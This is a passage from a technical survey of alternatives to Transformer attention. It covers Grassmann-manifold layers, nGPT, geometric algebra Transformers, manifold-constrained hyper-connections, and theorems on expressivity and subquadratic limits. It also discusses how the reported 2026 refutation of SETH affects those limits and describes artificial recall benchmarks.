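HELM keeps attention and changes its measure of similarity. Zhang (2025), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, removes attention altogether. The replacement uses a Grassmann manifold, here the set of all planes through the origin of a 32-dimensional space, in which each plane counts as a single point. In a model with hidden vectors of 256 entries, the layer works as follows:

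1. A learned matrix reduces each hidden vector h to a vector of 32 entries.
2. The layer pairs the short vector at each position with those at fixed offsets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 positions away.
3. For each pair u and v, it computes uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ for every i < j. With 32 entries there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such numbers, the Plücker coordinates of the plane that contains u and v. The layer divides them by their overall length.
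4. A second learned matrix converts the 496 numbers to 256, and the layer averages the results over the offsets to get a vector g.
5. A gate computes a number α between 0 and 1 for each entry, using both h and g, and the layer outputs αh + (1 − α)g.

Normalisation and an ordinary feedforward network follow.

A three-dimensional example shows what the Plücker coordinates record. For u = (1, 2, 0) and v = (0, 1, 3), they are 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, 1 × 3 − 0 × 0 = 3 and 2 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 6. Replacing v with u + v = (1, 3, 3) also gives (1, 3, 6), because u and u + v span the same plane as u and v. Doubling u gives (2, 6, 12), which is the same as (1, 3, 6) once each is divided by its length. Swapping u and v reverses the signs, so the layer retains their order.

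The layer therefore discards the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which attention relies on. The dot product of u and v is 2, and that of u and u + v is 7, so attention could give the second pair a much larger weight. The Grassmann layer gets identical coordinates for both pairs. The gate also takes h as input, which restores information about the current token but not about its partner.

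Two parallel vectors span only a line, so all their Plücker coordinates are zero. If a token occurs twice with the same vector, the pair contributes only a learned constant. Zhang adds position information to the vectors, so two occurrences of a word differ slightly. Dividing by length then magnifies this difference, and the plane may reflect the two positions more than the word. The encoding therefore handles repetition badly, although repetition is a useful clue in language, for instance when a name comes up again.

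The offsets are also fixed in advance. An attention layer can use a relevant token wherever it is, but the Grassmann layer always reads the same relative positions and weights them equally in the average. Information from beyond the largest offset has to pass through several layers, so six layers with a largest offset of 16 can carry it at most 96 positions.

Zhang's formulas pair position t with later positions (t + 1, t + 2 and so on), which Zhang describes as causal. This is backwards for next-token prediction, because an offset of 1 would let the model read the token it has to predict. Its perplexity should then be close to 1, but Zhang reports values above 260, so the software probably pairs each token with earlier ones, contrary to the formulas.

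With fixed offsets, computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. However, computed as written, the formulas need about 910,000 multiplications per token with six offsets, compared with about 390,000 for a full attention layer of the same width at 256 tokens. Averaging the Plücker coordinates before applying the second matrix, instead of after, would give the same output with about 270,000 multiplications. Zhang's implementation ran more slowly than attention at lengths up to 256 tokens, which Zhang attributes to unoptimised software.

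### The argument about "tensor lifting"

Zhang's case for the layer is partly philosophical. Attention turns a sequence of L hidden vectors into a table of L × L weights for every head, a step Zhang calls tensor lifting. Zhang argues that a major reason large models are opaque is that their many tables have too many degrees of freedom to summarise in a few invariants, quantities that describe the model's overall behaviour. Zhang instead treats hidden vectors as points on a "semantic manifold" and reasoning as movement across it. On this view, a model needs a good rule for moving its representations, and attention is only one such rule.

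Some of this is true by definition. Any set of hidden vectors lies in a flat space, which is a manifold, and any network with layers moves vectors. Calling the space "semantic" and the movement "reasoning" doesn't rule out any observation. The description would be testable if it specified the manifold's dimension or curvature, for example, or predicted which movements produce correct answers.

The claim about degrees of freedom has more content, but the numbers don't clearly support it. At 128 tokens, an attention layer with four heads has about 33,000 non-zero weights, while a Grassmann layer with six offsets has about 360,000 Plücker coordinates. Attention overtakes it only at around 1,500 tokens. Neither figure measures degrees of freedom, because both layers calculate these numbers from shorter vectors. Counting the entries in those vectors, the Grassmann layer is simpler, with 32 numbers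 per token compared with 512 in the queries and keys. However, this saving comes from the reduction to 32 entries, and an attention layer with short queries and keys would share it.

The remaining claims are empirical: a model without attention can predict language nearly as well as one with it, the layer can be faster on long texts, and its features are easier to interpret. Zhang tested the first claim on small models, whose perplexity was roughly 10 to 15 percent higher than a Transformer's. The paper proposes invariants for future study but does not compute any.

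In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) apply geometry to standard Transformers. They compare attention to general relativity, with queries and keys defining distances in a curved space. They concede that the query–key product is not a true metric (the rule that defines lengths in such a space). A metric is symmetric, but token A can attend strongly to token B while B barely attends to A. They also followed tokens through the layers of BERT, an early Transformer, and found that the paths turn more sharply than expected by chance. This is weak evidence for a curved space, because paths can bend in flat space too.

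In *Attention Geometry*, Candanedo (2026) identifies a deeper obstacle. Under certain conditions, attention that connects only nearby points behaves like heat spreading over a manifold. But attention also links distant points directly, and ordinary manifold geometry can't describe those links. If so, smooth movement on a manifold describes only part of what attention does and leaves out the long-range links, which are the hardest part to reproduce with a fixed-size memory.

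### Keeping vectors on a sphere

Geometry can also serve more modest purposes, as a constraint on a network that still uses attention. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to the hidden vector, whose length can therefore vary widely. Dot products then mix two things, how long the vectors are and how well their directions agree. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, fix the length of every hidden vector at 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. The update after an attention layer becomes

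h ← Norm(h + α(a − h))

where a is the layer's output, also rescaled to length 1, α is a learned step size for each entry, and Norm divides a vector by its length. Suppose h = (1, 0), a = (0, 1) and α = 0.05, the value at the start of training. The vector moves to (0.95, 0.05), and Norm returns it to the sphere at (0.999, 0.053), a turn of about 3 degrees. A standard Transformer would produce (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. The feedforward layers use the same rule. After every training step, the software also rescales the vectors that make up the weight matrices.

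With queries and keys of length 1, every score is a cosine between −1 and 1. The softmax can't separate such scores well, because the largest possible ratio between two weights is e², or about 7.4. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by √d instead of dividing by it, as the standard formula does, and let training adjust the scale. The final prediction needs a similar correction, because without it a model with 50,000 possible tokens could never give any token a probability above 0.015 percent.

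The sphere has positive curvature and offers no extra room for embedding trees. nGPT uses it to make training faster and steadier. Loshchilov and colleagues report that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard Transformer, though each step took longer. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the idea to hybrids of attention and Mamba-2.

### Building in symmetry

Geometric algebra Transformers are meant for data about objects in space, such as molecules or moving bodies. Rotating a molecule changes the coordinates of its atoms, but the forces between them keep the same strength and rotate with the molecule. A standard Transformer has to learn this from examples in many orientations. *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer et al., 2023) introduced a network built so that rotating, shifting or reflecting the input changes the output in the corresponding way, a property called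 equivariance.

This network's hidden state includes multivectors, sets of 16 numbers that can represent points, lines, planes and movements in three-dimensional space. *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal* (2023) summarises the construction. The designers worked out the most general linear maps on multivectors that respect the symmetry, and used only those. They adapted the normalisation and other operations to match, and chose attention weights that stay the same when the whole scene moves.

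Rotating u = (1, 2, 0) and v = (0, 1, 3) by a quarter turn about the third axis gives (−2, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 3), and their dot product is still 2. If attention weights depend only on quantities like this, rotation doesn't change them. The values rotate with the scene, so their weighted average does too.

In the feedforward layers, multivectors interact through the geometric product. For two ordinary vectors, this product keeps both the dot product and the Plücker coordinates. The dot product is 2 for u and v and 7 for u and u + v, while the Plücker coordinates are (1, 3, 6) for both pairs. The geometric product therefore separates the two pairs, which the Grassmann layer cannot distinguish. The benefits depend on the data having the symmetry. A sentence has no orientation in space, so there is little reason to expect these benefits in a general language model.

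### Manifold-constrained hyper-connections

DeepSeek's researchers applied a constraint to the connections between layers. Hyper-connections, an earlier proposal, replace the single hidden vector that each layer adds to with several parallel vectors, called streams, usually four:

X ← RX + wᵀF(rX)

X is a table with one row per stream. The weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer F, which may be attention or a feedforward network. The weights w distribute F's output among the streams, and the 4 × 4 matrix R mixes the streams. All these weights depend partly on the current hidden vectors.

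The weakness is that amplification compounds as a signal passes through one R after another. If each R enlarges the signal by 14 percent, 60 of them enlarge it about 2,600 times. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained mixing, along with a sudden rise in training loss. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires R to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1.

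With two streams, one doubly stochastic matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the streams hold 10 and 2, it turns them into 9.2 and 2.8, and the total remains 12. *cmHC* (2026) explains that a doubly stochastic matrix can't increase the overall length of the signal. The product of several such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this guarantee holds at any depth.

To obtain such a matrix, the software makes all entries positive with an exponential, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. Starting from rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), one round gives (0.57, 0.43) and (0.40, 0.60). The rows now add up to 1, but the columns add up to 0.97 and 1.03. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, which leaves small errors, and they measured amplification of up to about 1.6 across the whole network. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) removes the error by building R as a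 weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Every such average is exactly doubly stochastic. The number of permutations grows from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight, so the method in this form suits small numbers of streams.

The constraint prevents explosion, but repeated mixing can still make the streams alike. After 20 passes through the matrix above, values of 10 and 2 become about 6.05 and 5.95. A trained network can avoid this by mixing very little. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that the streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash exchange information mainly in early layers and remain nearly separate in layers 22 to 42. It also found that a typical attention or feedforward layer effectively uses about two of the four streams.

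The doubly stochastic matrices in this design form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, rather than the curved space its name suggests. Attention's computation still grows quadratically with sequence length, and Xie and colleagues measured a 6.7 percent increase in training time. If the design succeeds, that would support careful control of signals between layers, but it would not be evidence for or against using hyperbolic space or Grassmann manifolds.

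### Deriving attention variants from geometry

*Geometric State Space, Memory Representation and Architectures* (Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes a common framework for many of these layers. A text produces a memory, and a rule called an attention pairing turns that memory into a function that updates a token's vector. The memory can be the key-value list of softmax attention or the fixed-size sums of linear attention. In a third type, called Intention, the layer fits a regression from keys to values and applies it to the query.

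The framework separates what a layer stores from what a query can retrieve. In the earlier meeting-time example, linear attention returned 8 after writing 3 and 5. It would also return 8 after writing 1 and 7, so every query gives the same result for both histories. Xu and Wang call a representation faithful if different memories always produce different functions. A task that depends on the difference between two histories needs a representation that preserves that difference.

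New variants come from changing one part at a time. Xu and Wang first change the score, by mapping queries and keys onto a sphere, a projective space (whose points are lines through the origin) or a Grassmann manifold, and comparing them there. The softmax and the values remain. In the projective version, the score of a query q and a key k is, up to a constant,

(1 + q · k)² / ((1 + |q|²)(1 + |k|²))

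With u as the query, this gives 0.14 for the key v, 0.53 for u + v and the maximum of 1 for u itself. The score thus distinguishes v from u + v and is highest for an exact match, whereas Zhang's encoding gives the same result for v and u + v and zero for an exact match. The Grassmann version differs from Zhang's layer in a similar way. It turns each query or key of 32 entries into its own four-dimensional subspace of a 12-dimensional space, without losing information, and scores two subspaces by how closely they align. Zhang's layer forms one plane from two tokens and never compares planes. Its blind spots therefore do not come from Grassmann manifolds as such.

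In another of Xu and Wang's variants, the value a token contributes depends on the query. The token supplies v + cq, computed entry by entry, where c is a second learned vector. If an entry of v is 3 and the matching entry of c is 0.5, a query entry of 2 gives 4 and a query entry of −2 gives 2. A further variant enlarges the state of a linear attention head from 64 × 64 to 144 × 64 numbers so that the head can distinguish more keys.

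The framework is broad enough to include softmax attention, linear attention and recurrent networks, so fitting into it is no evidence that a layer works well. The framework helps designers list options and see what each one can't represent. Xu and Wang leave the choice among these options to experiment, and their experiments cover only image classification, with a single training run for each design.

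## What theorems show about each design

Xu and Wang ask which histories a memory can tell apart. Theorems answer this question for the main designs, as well as the wider question of expressivity, which is what problems a design can solve under some setting of its parameters. Some of these theorems need no unproven assumptions, but others rely on a conjecture, and one of the most widely used of those conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

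### Circuits, Transformers and shuffled cups

Theorists study expressivity by comparing networks with circuits, in which simple gates combine bits. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that cannot run in parallel. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These gates can read any number of bits and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate reads at most two bits, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 includes all of TC0, and theorists generally believe it also includes problems outside TC0.

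A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer consists of sums, products and exponentials that circuits with majority gates can compute in a fixed number of steps. As Merrill and colleagues recount, earlier proofs therefore place fixed-depth Transformers within TC0 if numbers inside the network have at most on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each token names two cups to swap, and the model has to give the final order. An NC1 circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds. A TC0 circuit would have to do the task with the same depth at every length. The task is NC1-complete, meaning that a simple procedure translates any problem in NC1 into it. So unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, no fixed-depth Transformer can track the cups at every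 length.

Some kinds of state tracking are easier. Whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s does not depend on their order, so majority gates can compute it by counting. Tracking three or four cups is also in TC0, even though the order of the shuffles matters. The argument requires at least five cups.

S4 and Mamba are recurrent, but this does not make it easy for them to track the cups. Merrill and co-authors proved in 2024 that both lie within TC0. Each entry of a layer's state has its own decay factor, so an early token's contribution to the output is its original value times a product of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute such products and add them up, so the result doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, even though the layer processes tokens in sequence.

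All of this depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which was still unproven when *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, was last checked on 10 August 2026. The entry also describes a possible route to a proof. Computing parity with majority-type gates at depth d is known to need about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) connections, with c about 2.41. At depth 5 that is n^1.012, only slightly more than one connection per input bit. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would separate the classes. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, researchers noticed a new lower bound for general circuits in a later OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. That bound concerns checking a list for duplicates and does not separate TC0 from NC1.

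### How a negative eigenvalue swaps two items

DeltaNet can avoid this limit because its update multiplies the state by a full matrix, I − βkkᵀ. The matrix leaves directions perpendicular to the key k unchanged and multiplies the direction of k by 1 − β, which is one of its eigenvalues. With β between 0 and 1, this eigenvalue cannot be negative, so a layer can erase what it stored under a key but cannot reverse its sign. Doubling β, as Merrill and colleagues do, extends the eigenvalue's range down to −1.

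With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the ordinary matrix and the doubled one are

I − kkᵀ = [½ ½; ½ ½], I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. If the state is (5, 7), the ordinary matrix turns it into (6, 6), which destroys the difference between the items. The doubled matrix turns it into (7, 5), a swap.

For five cups, the key has 1/√2 in the position of one swapped cup, −1/√2 in the position of the other, and zeros elsewhere. The layer can compute this key from the token that specifies the swap, so a single layer can track the cups through any number of swaps. Moving three cups round in a circle takes two swaps and therefore two updates.

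This construction needs β = 1, the extreme end of the range, but the formula keeps β strictly below 1, so a layer can only approximate a perfect swap unless rounding brings β to 1. With β = 0.99, the state (5, 7) becomes (6.98, 5.02), and after 100 such swaps the two entries are about 5.87 and 6.13. The order is still correct, but noise can now easily reverse it. Decay makes this worse by shrinking the whole state. Merrill and colleagues also note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use their recurrent layers without the doubling, so the swap construction does not apply to those models.

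### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

Recall is the weak point of recurrent layers, and a counting argument proves it. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values. Suppose a model with a three-bit state reads a string of As and Bs and then has to repeat it. There are 16 strings of four letters but only 8 states, so some strings must leave the model in the same state. The model then gives the same output for each of those strings, so it can repeat at most 8 of the 16 correctly. With ten letters, it can repeat at most 8 of 1,024. This limit holds for any training method or update rule.

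*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) credits Jelassi and colleagues (2024) with the theorem that separates Transformers from recurrent networks on copying. The counting argument proves the part about recurrent networks. A Transformer can copy a long text by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writing the token that follows them there. Its key-value cache still contains the whole text, so this method fails only where the same few tokens appear more than once with different tokens after them.

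The counting limit is loose for real models. The 1.05 MiB state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 8.8 million bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so by counting alone that layer could hold about 520,000 random tokens. Recall fails far earlier, as DeltaNet's retrieval scores showed, and collisions between keys explain such failures better than state size does.

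The argument also requires the question to come after the text. If a recurrent model receives the name to look for before the text, it can ignore everything else, so a small state is enough.

### A problem for which both layers are necessary

Since Transformers are good at recall and DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track state, a hybrid of the two should be able to do both. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can also solve a problem that neither architecture can solve alone. In this problem, called state-based recall, the input is a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between variables. The model must output the bit at the position that the first variable holds after the swaps.

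In an example with three variables, the list is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with positions numbered from 0, and the variables start as a = 4, b = 2 and c = 5. The program swaps a with b, then b with c, then a with c. Variable a holds 2 after the first swap and 4 after the last, and the bit at position 4 is 1.

A hybrid can solve this with one switch between layer types, in either order. The recurrent layer can track the positions through the swaps, and attention can then look up position 4. Or attention can look up the bits first, giving a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, and the recurrent layer can then swap the bits, leaving 1 in a. Problems of this kind occur in code that uses variables to index into a list.

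The theorem's impossibility proof for Transformers relies on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, because a Transformer that solved state-based recall at every length could also track five cups. The proof for recurrent models needs no conjecture. A recurrent model fails even if the swaps change nothing, because it has to retrieve an arbitrary bit from an arbitrarily long list. The positive result assumes an idealised attention, which softmax can only approximate, that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives the rest exactly zero.

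Merrill and colleagues also proved that hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating formulas such as "(1 and 0) or 1", if enough blank tokens follow the input to allow the extra computation. Transformers with such padding solve exactly the problems in TC0. The padding may add a lot of computation, because its length can grow as a power of the input length. If a problem needed n² blanks, an input of 1,000 tokens would grow to about a million, and the attention layers' computation would grow with the square of that length.

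### Chained lookups and the limits of adding recurrent layers

Another 2026 theorem supports the opposite conclusion. Ye and colleagues studied questions that require a chain of lookups, such as "On which floor does Bob's manager work?" The text lists the floor of each office, then each employee's office, then everyone's manager, and ends with the question about Bob. A recurrent layer processes the text from left to right, so it would have to store nearly all of the tables before the question shows which entries are needed. Full attention can go back to earlier entries, but each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and a layer can do only a limited number of them.

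A small Transformer with L + 1 attention layers can handle a chain of L steps. Ye and colleagues proved that a hybrid with L − 1 attention layers fails on long enough texts, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each one. For L = 2, that means one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers. The proof covers any recurrent layer with a fixed-size state, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, and does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Ye and colleagues divide the text among several players and count the bits the layers let them exchange.

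A text of n tokens is "long enough" for the theorem to apply when heads × entries per head × bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L−2)). With 32 heads of 128 entries and 16 bits, that product is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, and for L = 2 the exponent is 1/1,024. The text would therefore need at least 2^16,384 tokens, a number with almost 5,000 digits. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say that its real-world implications need testing.

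Ye and colleagues prove that recurrent layers, however many there are, cannot make up for missing attention layers on this task. Their theorem does not show that a hybrid is weaker than a Transformer with the same number of attention layers, because earlier work had already shown that L full attention layers fail at the same task. The result is compatible with Merrill and colleagues' theorem, where the recurrent layers contribute state tracking and attention still does the lookup. Replacing three quarters of a Transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers could therefore improve state tracking and weaken lookup.

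Ye and colleagues prove a related result about sparse attention that compresses blocks of B tokens and reads only some blocks in full. The task is to decide, for each number in a list, whether it and some earlier number sum to a multiple of M. One full attention layer can do this with a single head of three entries. For a single block-sparse layer, the total size must grow in proportion to B log n, because a block's summary must represent every number that might matter. The bound does not cover networks with several such layers.

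### Can anything do attention's work in subquadratic time?

The theorems discussed so far concern particular designs. Researchers have also tried to prove more generally that no method can reproduce what attention does in truly subquadratic time, meaning time proportional to n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above 0, such as n^1.99.

Alman and Song (2023) found a threshold for approximating attention, which *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) summarises for vectors whose dimension grows like log n. If the numbers in the queries, keys and values grow more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they grow as fast as √log n and the SETH conjecture holds, no truly subquadratic algorithm can reach an error of 1 divided by a certain power of n on all inputs.

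Alman and Song divide each dot product by the number of entries, so if no entry exceeds b, no score exceeds b². For one key to outweigh n others, its exponential must be roughly n times theirs, which requires b to grow like √log n, the threshold. Below that size, no single key can outweigh the rest, and a polynomial with fairly few terms approximates the exponential. Such a polynomial splits into a query part and a key part, like the similarity function in linear attention.

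An error bound of 1 divided by a large power of n is far stricter than any language model needs. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, extended the hardness result to much larger errors, again under SETH. With values between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, and they proved that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error at the same threshold. They also proved that, during generation, no method can guarantee to find in truly sublinear time per token a small set of keys that receives much of the attention, even if software spends a long time organising the key-value cache in advance. This result is directly relevant to the approximate indexes proposed for sparse attention, but it concerns the worst possible input, and the vectors of a trained model may be much easier to search.

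Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, studied a document-similarity task instead of the attention formula. Each of n documents is represented by a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains, and the model has to find the most or least similar pair. They proved that, assuming SETH, no truly subquadratic model can do this, whatever its architecture. They also proved, without relying on a conjecture, that one attention layer with small feedforward networks before and after it can decide whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold.

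The theorem also covers the orthogonal vectors problem (OV), which asks whether any two lists have a dot product of 0. For documents, this means whether any two share no keyword. Attention can check this by making each score −10 times the dot product and adding a reference token that always scores −5. The reference token has the value 0 and every other token has the value 1. With ten documents, the output is about 0.99 if there is an orthogonal partner. If there is none, the reference token gets most of the weight and the output is about 0.06. Longer inputs need a multiplier larger than 10.

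### From satisfiability to orthogonal vectors

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause. Each clause joins at most k variables or their negations with "or". Under SETH, for every ε above 0 there is a k for which k-SAT with N variables cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)N) steps. Roughly, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ᴺ choices. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εN) steps for some ε above 0.

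An example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) shows how such a formula becomes a problem about vectors:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

The variables divide into an x half and a y half. Each choice of values for one half gives a list with a 1 for every clause that the choice leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for every other clause. The list is (1, 0, 0) for x = (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for y = (1, 0). No clause has a 1 in both lists, so their dot product is 0 and the two choices together satisfy the formula.

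A formula with N variables yields n = 2^(N/2) vectors for each half of its variables. An algorithm that solved OV in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, contradicting SETH. So SETH implies the OV conjecture, that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves OV even when the vectors have only c log n entries, for a large enough c. A fast algorithm for formulas does not automatically give a fast one for OV, so the OV conjecture could hold even if SETH is false.

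### The conjectures after October 2026

SETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in 2^(O(N log log N / √log N)) steps for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of N, which refutes both ETH and the stronger SETH. OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. The checked version has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

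The saving appears only at enormous sizes. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log N / √log N is 1 at 65,536 variables and still 0.66 at 2¹⁰⁰. But the theorems about attention relied on SETH at all sizes, so their lower bounds no longer follow. Alman and Song's proof still shows that SETH implies their lower bound, but SETH is false. This does not prove that a fast algorithm for attention exists, and the new algorithms for formulas do not provide one.

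The OV conjecture remains open even for pairs of vectors, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). If it holds, much of Alman and Yu's result can be recovered. A model that finds the least similar pair of documents also shows whether any pair has similarity 0, so it solves OV. An attention layer can solve OV too, so under the conjecture no truly subquadratic algorithm could evaluate every attention layer accurately. The sharper bounds of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues rely on the difficulty of another problem, finding an approximately closest pair of vectors, which Rubinstein derived from SETH in 2018. These bounds can be recovered only if that difficulty can be derived from the OV conjecture instead.

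| Result | Assumes | Standing of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth Transformers, S4 and Mamba cannot track five cups at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open in August 2026 |
| A fixed-size state cannot copy arbitrarily long text | Nothing | |
| A Transformer cannot solve state-based recall (Merrill and colleagues) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open in August 2026 |
| Recurrent layers cannot replace missing attention layers in chained lookups (Ye and colleagues) | Nothing | |
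| No truly subquadratic approximation of attention (Alman and Song; Haverbeck and colleagues) | SETH | False |
| No truly subquadratic model finds the most or least similar documents (Alman and Yu) | SETH | False; the least-similar case also follows from the OV conjecture, which is open |

It is harder to say how far to trust the OV conjecture, because two of the reasons for believing it no longer hold. The first was SETH. The second came from *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018), which connected a version of OV for longer vectors to other hard problems. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for detecting certain patterns in networks, and lists that version of OV among the problems whose lower bounds are no longer justified. Two other central conjectures about running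 times, concerning sums of three numbers and shortest paths, were also disproved that October.

Brunner and colleagues point out that no one has refuted the version of SETH in which clauses can have any length. The translation from formulas to vectors also works for such clauses, with one entry per clause, so this version still supports the OV conjecture for longer vectors. The hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues recommend in place of ETH is too weak to support the conjecture. It rules out running times of 2^(N^(1−ε)), but an OV algorithm taking n^1.9 steps would only give a running time of 2^(0.95N), which the hypothesis allows.

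Chukhin also proved, without assuming any conjecture, that constant-depth circuits of "and" and "or" gates need nearly n² gates to solve OV when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. These circuits have no majority gates, so they are weaker than TC0 and cannot represent an attention layer. The proof is evidence that OV is hard, but it does not establish a limit on neural networks.

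### Training, practical lengths and visible reasoning

A proof that a design can solve a task does not show that training will find the solution. Alman and Yu argue that this is less of a concern for their constructions, which are simple and use matrices with few non-zero entries and small numbers. Impossibility theorems do not have this weakness, because if no parameter setting solves the task, training cannot find one.

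Most of the theorems concern arbitrarily long inputs, which limits what they show about inputs of a particular length. A Transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can track state by merging neighbouring steps, as the NC1 circuit does. If each round of merging took one layer, 20 layers would handle about a million swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a model with a fixed number of layers must fail at some length, but the theorem does not give that length, which could be 50 swaps or more than any practical task requires.

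Most of these limits also apply only when a model answers without first writing out intermediate steps. With visible reasoning, the model reads each step back as part of the text, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the problem. A Transformer can write out the order of the cups after every swap, and each new line requires only the previous line and the next swap. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that a Transformer of constant size can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm this way, and that a single layer with visible reasoning can follow chained lookups that L layers cannot follow without it. Writing a line for each of 1,000 swaps requires generating at least 1,000 tokens.

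Recurrent models gain less than Transformers from writing out their reasoning, because the written steps enter the same fixed-size state as everything else and the model cannot look up a step that the state has lost. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wen and colleagues that a recurrent network with written reasoning is stronger than one without it, but still exponentially weaker than a Transformer with it on some algorithmic problems, under mild complexity assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest adding some attention as one remedy.

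Visible reasoning does not avoid a bound on total running time either. If the OV conjecture holds, a recurrent model that spends a constant amount of computation on each token would have to write close to n² tokens to compare n documents, which would eliminate its advantage over attention.

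## Tests on small artificial tasks

Researchers train models on artificial tasks to find out whether training reaches the solutions that theorems show are possible. A program can generate unlimited examples of such a task and check the answers. Each task isolates one ability that ordinary text mixes with many others, and it gives clear results with little compute. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that at a common academic scale (1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), changing the random seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent, while designs differ by only 1 or 2 percent. On an artificial task, one design may score 90 percent and another 5 percent.

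An artificial task may leave out whatever makes the ability it tests hard in real text, as early tests of recall did.

### Associative recall

In an associative recall test, the model reads pairs of keys and values, then must give the value that followed one of the keys. Early versions asked a single question at the end and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions, a family of attention replacements that mix tokens using fixed learned filters, solved them perfectly at most lengths. But in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on ordinary text and found that attention still predicted better. On average, 82 percent of the gap came from 6.4 percent of the tokens. These tokens completed a two-token phrase that had already appeared in the text but was fairly rare in the training data. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters had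 a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion parameters, had 3.43.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, with inputs such as

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The test uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and each text contains many questions. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 entries at every length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many entries as the text had tokens.

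The same researchers then tried to fix this weakness in real language models. At about 360 million parameters, a simple gated convolution model had a perplexity of 11.01, compared with 9.44 for a Transformer. Adding attention to three layers of the convolution model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, lowered its perplexity to 9.54. Adding it at random tokens instead gave 12.94. This is strong evidence that poor recall caused most of the gap, because attention helped where recall was likely to be needed.

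### Copying and phone books

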